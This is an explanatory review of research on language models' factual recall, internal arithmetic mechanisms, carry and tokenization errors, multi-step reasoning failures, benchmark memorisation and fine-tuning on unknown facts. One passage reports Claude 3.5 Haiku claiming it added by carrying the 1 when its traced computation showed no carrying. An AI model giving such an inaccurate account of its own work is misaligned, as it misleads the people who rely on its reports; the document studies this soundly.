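A correct multiple-choice answer shows that a model stores a fact, but not that it can recall the fact unaided, because the answer is in the prompt. A model asked which band Paterson formed, with Love and Money among the options, can start from each band and check its bassist, which is the direction it learned. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidates and check them. It cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

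### Why thinking helps

When models trained to think did so before answering factual questions, such as who played bass in a band, they were correct more consistently across the eight attempts. Calderon and colleagues therefore reject the idea that thinking helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. That explanation fits the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were told to reason. Reasoning made them more likely to get at least one answer right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

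Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the model writes. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and about 28% with real thinking. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation each token allows. Accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

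The content of the thinking text also matters. The researchers extracted the related facts from it, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking in the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after reading a list of facts about the earlier kings. Thinking lets a model write its own version of the context that WikiProfile supplies in its encoding tests.

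A model can also write false facts while thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's final answers on SimpleQA Verified were right 41.4% of the time when every fact it wrote while thinking was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

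Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains in other models. Thinking raised the TriviaQA score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 from 41.4% to 55.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models and two sets of factual questions, but it lowered mathematics scores in three of the four models. Apparently, the models do not by default think in the way most useful for recall. A later section describes how reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve this.

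### Hidden knowledge

A model's activations may distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when its output does not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025). They asked tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

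"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a score ranked the right answer higher. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model calls it true when asked. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

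One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, but the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

The probe has an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples to recognise correct answers from the model's internal states. It also scores answers it is given, so it tests recognition, as multiple choice does. Asking the models whether an answer was true worked better than any other score based on their output, and for Llama it came fairly close to the probe. Some of the knowledge that the usual questions miss can therefore be found by asking the model to judge an answer.

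Recognising a correct answer is of limited use if the model never generates it. Choosing the candidate answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The same method would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the candidates whenever it was missing.

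## How language models add numbers, and where sums go wrong

A model has to calculate most sums instead of recalling them. When it answers without first writing out its reasoning, it makes one pass through its layers for each token of the answer. Researchers have traced these passes most closely for small numbers, which many models read and write as single tokens. Longer sums take up several tokens, and the model has to write their first digits before their last ones.

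### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in four pretrained models by swapping activations between runs on different problems. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the upper half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this work. (A neuron is one of the activations inside an MLP.)

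Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to remainders, for example when the first number is even. Each neuron changes the scores only a little, but the correct answer, 158, fits more of the rules than other answers do, so it gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

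Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, perhaps because some failed to respond when they should have. The difference was small, so it only partly explains the errors.

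In Pythia-6.9B, these rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic after 23,000 of its 143,000 training steps. A base model therefore learns its method of adding small numbers well before alignment tuning starts.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a few components describe most of what the models use when adding a number a:

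a, and cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first component is a straight line that tracks the size of the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which the numbers go round once every T steps. Together, the line and circles make a helix. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so the position shows the last digit. The circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

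A model can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, just as a clock hand that starts at 9 and moves forward six hours ends at 3. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the angles. The helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 than of the other two models.

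Circles may help because a line alone is too imprecise. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on a line but far apart on the small circles. The researchers fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number representations, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for the model itself.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer's MLP instead cut it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, each of which calculates the sum on circles of one period.

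The same neurons help with dates. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When it answered a month question wrongly, the internal sum was still right in 63% of the tests. Many of these errors therefore arose after the addition.

### One sum worked through

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the same research in plain language and works through 6 + 8 circle by circle. The method gives the following for 36 + 59.

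| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The three small circles show that the answer is odd and ends in 5, but 85, 95 and 105 all fall at the same points on them. The large circle and the line give the size of the answer, though less precisely.

In 2025 Anthropic traced the same sum in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it splits the work in a similar way. One path estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. A parallel path works out the last digit, using features (patterns of activations with a recognisable meaning) that act like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which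 has the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but the trace showed no carrying.

This division also helps explain some errors. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of its numeric wrong answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. Two numbers that differ by 10 share a position on all three small circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the errors arise when the model converts the helix into an answer. They had first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

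Errors in multiplication can follow a similar pattern. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplication by small Qwen3.5 models. When the 2-billion-parameter model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use no general algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one. Their findings are more compatible than these conclusions suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a simple rule and also reads a position on the circle with T = 2. But circles poorly describe some other features, such as those in Claude 3.5 Haiku for sums that start with a particular digit. All of this evidence concerns numbers that fit in one token or have only two digits.

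### Why carries are hard from left to right

People who add on paper work from right to left, so they have each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first. In the earlier example, 4,738 + 2,964, the hundreds digits add up to 16, so the answer has a 6 or a 7 in that place, depending on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, which carries 1 into the tens, and the tens then carry 1 into the hundreds, so the correct hundreds digit is 7. A model that misses the carry into the hundreds writes 7,602.

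Writing the last digit first would make carries easier to work out, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, because the model would only need to look at the column it had just finished. For example, if the two digits in that column add up to 9 and the model has written 0 below them, the column received a carry and must pass one on, but if it has written 9, there is no carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), propose that models writing from left to right look only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens digits add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are, but not for 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units. They used 100 sums of each kind to test three models that write one digit per token, and recorded how often the first digit was right.

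| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, without a carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

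The models have trouble with the sums the theory predicts, but they score higher than they could if they used only the next column to predict carries. A model with that limit could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum. If it predicted a carry 77% of the time, it would get 77% of one kind right and 23% of the other. Whatever the percentage, the two scores would add up to about 100%. The models' scores add up to between 143% and 174%, so the models must get some information from the units column.

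The theory's predicted maximum accuracy is also doubtful. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-column lookahead gets the first digit right in at most 97.4% of two-number sums. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common and comes up one time in ten. Correcting for this lowers the maximum to 95%. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, which is above both figures.

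An intervention gives better evidence that models look ahead at all. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on 347 + 482, which has a carry from the tens, and took activations from the neurons that handle the tens digit. They then inserted those activations into a run on 347 + 231, which has no carry. The probability of the correct hundreds digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by about 49.

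Adding more than two numbers makes the problem worse, because carries can be larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 88% for four numbers and 54% for eleven. Measured accuracy also fell, and for the longest sums it fell further than predicted.

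Llama 3 avoids the problem for short numbers by writing three digits as one token. The 8-billion-parameter version got the first digit right in all the sums whose tens digits add up to 9. With six-digit numbers, the difficulty reappears at the boundary between tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right 67% of the time when the hundreds column produced the carry itself, and 48% of the time when the carry came from the tens and passed through the hundreds. It got that digit right only 79% of the time even without any carry, so carries don't explain all of its errors.

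Later research also points to carries as the main source of error. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a probe could usually recover the correct column sum, without the carry, from a model's activations while it added three numbers. A minority of errors may still come from adding a column wrongly. But a long chain of carries does not always make a sum harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three tuned checkpoints, which scored at least 96.8% on sums in which a carry runs through every column, but only 66 to 74% on sums with digit patterns that suggest a long chain without producing one.

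### Misaligned numbers and close carries

Much larger models also make carry errors when the numbers are longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of the same length and write only the answer. Each system got 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. A response counted as correct if any number in it matched the true sum. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer in every system except one that could run code. Most systems made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The paper does not state how much reasoning the models could do before answering, so its results may not all come from direct calculation.

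Two kinds of mistake account for most wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an error as misalignment if at least its first six digits match such a shifted sum, for shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

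The other kind is a close carry error. A close carry is a column whose total, including any carry it receives, is 9 or 10. The researchers count an error as this kind if the first wrong digit from the left is 1 too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, or if the digit is 1 too low and that column adds up to 10. The wrong answer 7,602 fits because its hundreds digit is 1 too low and the tens column adds up to 10.

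| Model | Wrong answers that fit either kind | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so a high one does not mean the model was often wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced answers at least 50% too long, occasionally with thousands of digits.

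A rough estimate would expose many errors caused by misaligned digits, because these can distort the entire answer. It would not reveal a missed carry in the middle of a 50-digit number, since a carry error usually changes only a few digits.

### Three-digit tokens

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate on long numbers when their length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a final token. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, but 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. When the length is a multiple of three, the tokens match the groups that people separate with commas. Otherwise, the shorter final token shifts the place value of every earlier group.

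GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also have three-digit tokens, and their misalignment errors followed the same three-digit pattern. Bie and colleagues found no such pattern in the models that process one digit at a time. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places, while in the Gemini and Gemma models it was typically one. These shifts match the length of one token in each model, which suggests that the models misalign numbers by one token.

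Shorter tokens are not clearly better, though, because the models with one-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that mixing token lengths cancels some of the benefit. They also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right. The tested models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so comparing them cannot show which design is best.

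### How accuracy falls with length

Bie and colleagues describe close carry errors with a simple model. Suppose that a language model gets every other column right, and that at each close carry it makes a mistake with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − p, and two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For a sum with n close carries,

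accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

On average, about 19% of columns are close carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9, and 9 add up to 10. A column is a close carry if its digits add up to 9 or 10 when it receives no carry, or to 8 or 9 when it receives one. In either case, 19 pairs qualify.

A small error rate matters more in longer sums because they have more close carries. A random 100-digit sum has about 19. If the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. For a 20-digit sum, with about four close carries, the probability is 96%. To get 99% of 100-digit sums right, the model could make only about one mistake in 1,900 close carries. Researchers apply similar reasoning to the steps of a longer solution, which the next section discusses.

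The formula also predicts where the first mistake should occur. The chance of getting the first i close carries right and then making an error on the next is p(1 − p)ⁱ. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, then compared the predicted and observed positions of the first error. The two often agreed closely, with the best fit for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

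The test left out answers with other kinds of error, so the formula overstates accuracy for a model that often misaligns numbers. The formula also treats all close carries as equally hard. In 10 of the 19 pairs, the digits add up to 9, the case Baeumel and colleagues found difficult. In the other 9 pairs, looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry. So p may be an average of a higher rate and a lower one.

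### What code execution changes

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the exception among the seven systems. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, which removed the carry problem, and its accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers grew longer. It still made mistakes when it failed to run a program or incorrectly copied the result, which could be up to 101 digits long.

The transformer architecture allows exact addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained to add six-digit numbers accurately and explains the method it learned. The larger models, trained on general text, have apparently not learned an equally reliable procedure for long numbers.

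*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) builds an exact arithmetic circuit directly into the parameters of two small models released in 2026, Qwen 3.5 4B and Granite 4.2 3B. Each model then correctly answered 1,193 of 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits. In all seven of the Qwen model's failures, the circuit produced every digit correctly, and the error came after the circuit switched off and the language model continued writing.

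## Errors in multi-step problems and the effect of familiar numbers

A model that can add is more accurate with some numbers than with others. Carries and token boundaries explain part of the difference, and another part depends on how often the numbers, symbols and type of problem appeared in the training text. Problems with several steps lead to further errors because the model also has to choose the steps and use each result in the next one.

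### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested the base model GPT-J on multiplication and addition problems in which the first number was below 100 and the second was from 1 to 50. GPT-J's training text is public, so they could count how often each first number appeared in it. They then compared the model's accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of these numbers.

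With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of multiplication problems correctly, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between common and rarer numbers. For addition, it answered 88.2% correctly, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. When the researchers instead counted how often a number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, the gap for multiplication grew to 89.9 points.

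Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small and round numbers dominate training text. These numbers are also easier to multiply by, but difficulty does not easily explain why GPT-J did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

Frequency mattered much less when the rule was simple. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right and showed no frequency gap. It got only 45.4% right when converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, and the gap was 55 points.

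### Common and rare tasks

Two calculations can be equally complex but differ in how often people write about them. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked five models to calculate 9x/5 + 32 and 7x/5 + 31 for whole-number values of x up to 999. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the second has no special use. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well on the first and poorly on the second. Llama 3 showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

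The models also did better when the correct answer was a common piece of text. When they counted the words in a list, accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10. GPT-4's accuracy was more closely related to how common the correct number is in text (a correlation of 0.84, ignoring the sign) than to its size (0.70). McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

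A list has only one correct count, so for a perfect model the first term on the right would be zero for every other number, and the second term would not matter. When a real model gives some probability to both 29 and 30 as the number of words in a list, it tends to answer 30, because 30 is more common in text.

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). The model scored about the same on the common and rare formulas, but familiarity still affected its accuracy on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, it was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages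 to 92% for the most likely. Later reasoning models may be less sensitive to familiarity, since o1-preview still had a lot of room to improve on these tasks.

### Addition with unfamiliar symbols

A model that has learned addition as a rule independent of notation should still be able to add when the ten digits are replaced with other symbols. Yan, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (April 2025) by telling models which symbol replaced each digit and asking for sums in the new symbols.

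| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives 7.5% as the highest score with symbols, which its own results contradict.)

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying rules. The test doesn't fully support this, because a model must also translate the symbols correctly at every step. In one of their examples, a model adds 1,364 and 2,638 written as letters. It applies the general procedure taught in school, working through the columns from right to left, but adds the letters for 9 and 1 and gets 9 because the notation is new.

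Reasoning models did better with symbols. On a test of adding the digits in each position, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.9% with symbols, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary sums, written only in digits, raised Qwen2.5 7B's score with digits to 97.2% but lowered its score with symbols to zero.

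*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a similar lack of transfer. The researchers taught arithmetic to two pretrained billion-parameter models, using new tokens for all the digits and operators. The models were no better than much smaller ones at handling a new zero token that had not appeared in this training, although the ordinary zero had appeared many times in their pretraining data.

### Learning the digits out of order

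Small models trained only on arithmetic can learn procedures that depend on patterns in the data. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. It learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units. People learn the opposite order, because carries move from right to left. The model learned the digits in the same order even when it had to write the answer starting with the units.

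The researchers traced this to how well each digit predicts the answer. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is more likely to be in the thousands. But a final 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers make every value equally likely. Digits below the hundreds help only when combined with other information, such as the carry out of their column. The model therefore starts with the one digit that has a simple statistical link to the answer, and this seems to make the others learnable. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model's errors on the lower digits stayed close to chance.

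A 100-million-parameter model and a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1B learned the digits of the answer in the same order. Training on worked solutions changed the order but did not produce the one people use. In multiplication by a single digit, the model learned the digits from both ends, with the units early and the middle digits last.

### Missing facts and unreliable procedures

Training data limits factual recall and arithmetic in different ways. McCoy and colleagues also asked their five models for the birthdays of public figures, and accuracy depended strongly on how common the name was. For most of their other tasks, such as ciphers, the familiarity of the input had little or no effect. A model has to remember a birthday, but its accuracy on a sum depends on how reliable a procedure it has learned for that kind of sum.

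Razeghi and colleagues found a larger accuracy gap in arithmetic when they counted how often numbers appeared together with their answers, and such joint counts also matter for facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the number of times a subject and its answer appeared together predicted how simply a model represented the relation between them (a correlation of 0.82) better than the subject's own frequency did (0.66). For sums, however, joint counts may partly measure how easy the calculation is.

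The remedy for missing data also depends on what is missing. Reasoning cannot supply a missing birthday, but it let o1-preview handle the rare formula about as well as the common one, because the rare one breaks down into operations the model could already perform.

### Wrong plans, wrong calculations and miscopied numbers

Solving a word problem takes a plan as well as calculations. In one problem from GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned earlier, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. He writes 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 pages a year. A model might leave the second friend out of its plan and get 312. It might also plan correctly but miscalculate 12 × 52 as 614, or copy 52 as 25 and correctly calculate 12 × 25 = 300.

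Ye, Xu, Allen-Zhu and Li studied planning on its own in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024). They trained small models from scratch on invented problems in which some quantities depend on others, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. They kept the calculations easy by using only the numbers 0 to 22 and starting again at 0 after 22, so that 17 + 13 = 7. The models solved 99% of new problems like those in training. They also solved many that needed more steps than any in training, which they could not have done by memorising solutions.

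Before the model wrote anything, a probe could usually identify which quantities the solution would need. Some correct solutions contained unnecessary steps, and in 51 to 84% of these cases, depending on the test, the probe had already classified the unnecessary quantity as needed. These planning mistakes were therefore present in the model's activations before its first word, and were not caused by an unlucky choice of token.

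To study wrong answers, Ye and colleagues probed the model at a later point, just before it first tried to calculate a quantity without the values it needed. In roughly 40 to 60% of these cases, the probe classified the quantity as needed and ready to calculate, although the probe was right about 98% of the time overall. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made similar mistakes on these problems, but the researchers had no access to those models' activations.

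There is less evidence about copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models copy sequences of rare tokens less accurately than common ones, even though copying doesn't require knowing what the tokens mean. Zhao and colleagues found that a small model trained to sort four numbers sometimes mixed the digits of two similar numbers, for example by writing 6,582 and 6,689 in place of 6,589 and 6,682. This happened in 6.6% of cases when sorting two numbers by their second digits and by their last digits gave opposite orders, and in 3.6% when both gave the same order.

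### How errors accumulate

Even rare mistakes add up over a long solution. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, derive how fast this happens. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and after a mistake has a probability c of returning to a correct value at the next step. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

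The first term covers a model that was right and stays right, and the second covers a model that was wrong and recovers. Without recovery, accuracy after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for close carries. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps would be right 61% of the time after 50 steps. With recovery, accuracy levels off at c / (c + ε). If the same model has a 4% chance of recovering from a mistake at each step, it is right 82% of the time after 50 steps and never falls below 80%.

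Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a model that continues from a wrong number would reach the right one only by luck. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but may not be for one that does. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely become more accurate by changing their approach in the middle of a solution. Redoing a single calculation is a smaller correction than changing the approach, so this finding does not settle how large c is.

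*Faith and Fate* mainly tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps did not fix this. When the models wrote out their working, steps calculated correctly from a wrong earlier number usually outnumbered steps calculated incorrectly.

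The working did not always determine the answer, though. When the model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the fine-tuning data, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have remembered some of these products from pretraining. If so, its accuracy would not depend on the steps in the way the formula assumes.

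### Testing for memorised benchmarks

A model may also do well on a benchmark because its questions appeared in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this by having people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Human solvers completed an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones in the same time, so the new set was not harder.

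Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to drop more, which is consistent with having memorised some of them, but this probability explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Even models with large drops could solve new problems, and Phi-2, which scored 6% lower, still solved more than half of GSM1k.

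In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new sets. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B and larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

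The researchers suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Part of their evidence is weak. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were over 12 points apart, but a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points by chance alone. The results from the 21 models are not independent evidence either, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have had slightly easier numbers.

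Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect, a drop in accuracy of up to 65%, when they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. This suggests faulty planning more than memorised answers, because a model that uses the extra number has misjudged which quantities it needs.

By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, so it could barely distinguish them. More recent tests use longer problems. Zhao and colleagues lengthened 50 problems based on GSM8K by as many as six clauses, each with another amount to include in the total. All ten open models they tested, including those tuned for mathematics, became less accurate as the problems grew. A common mistake was to leave out an amount or count it twice.

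## What supervised fine-tuning does to existing knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning can add to the pretraining errors described so far, because the people who write the example answers may know more than the model. Gao (2021) pointed out this problem early on in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same argument in 2023. In his example, reported by The Decoder, the fine-tuning data includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", but the pretraining text never mentioned the film. The answer is correct, but for the model it is a guess, so the example may teach the model to guess.

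### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this question in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions made from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

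| Category | Top answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Some "unknown" facts may be ones the model has encoded but fails to recall. If so, fine-tuning did little to help the models recall them, since the tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

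The researchers fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done little or no harm, since removing them from the training set barely changed accuracy.

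After 50 epochs the model had learned every training example, and the examples with unknown facts had lowered its accuracy. In the worst case, the training set contained only unknown facts, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. These models always gave an answer, so lower accuracy means more wrong answers.

A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy, in percentage points:

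accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 points, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. Both effects were less than half as large on kinds of questions not in the training set.

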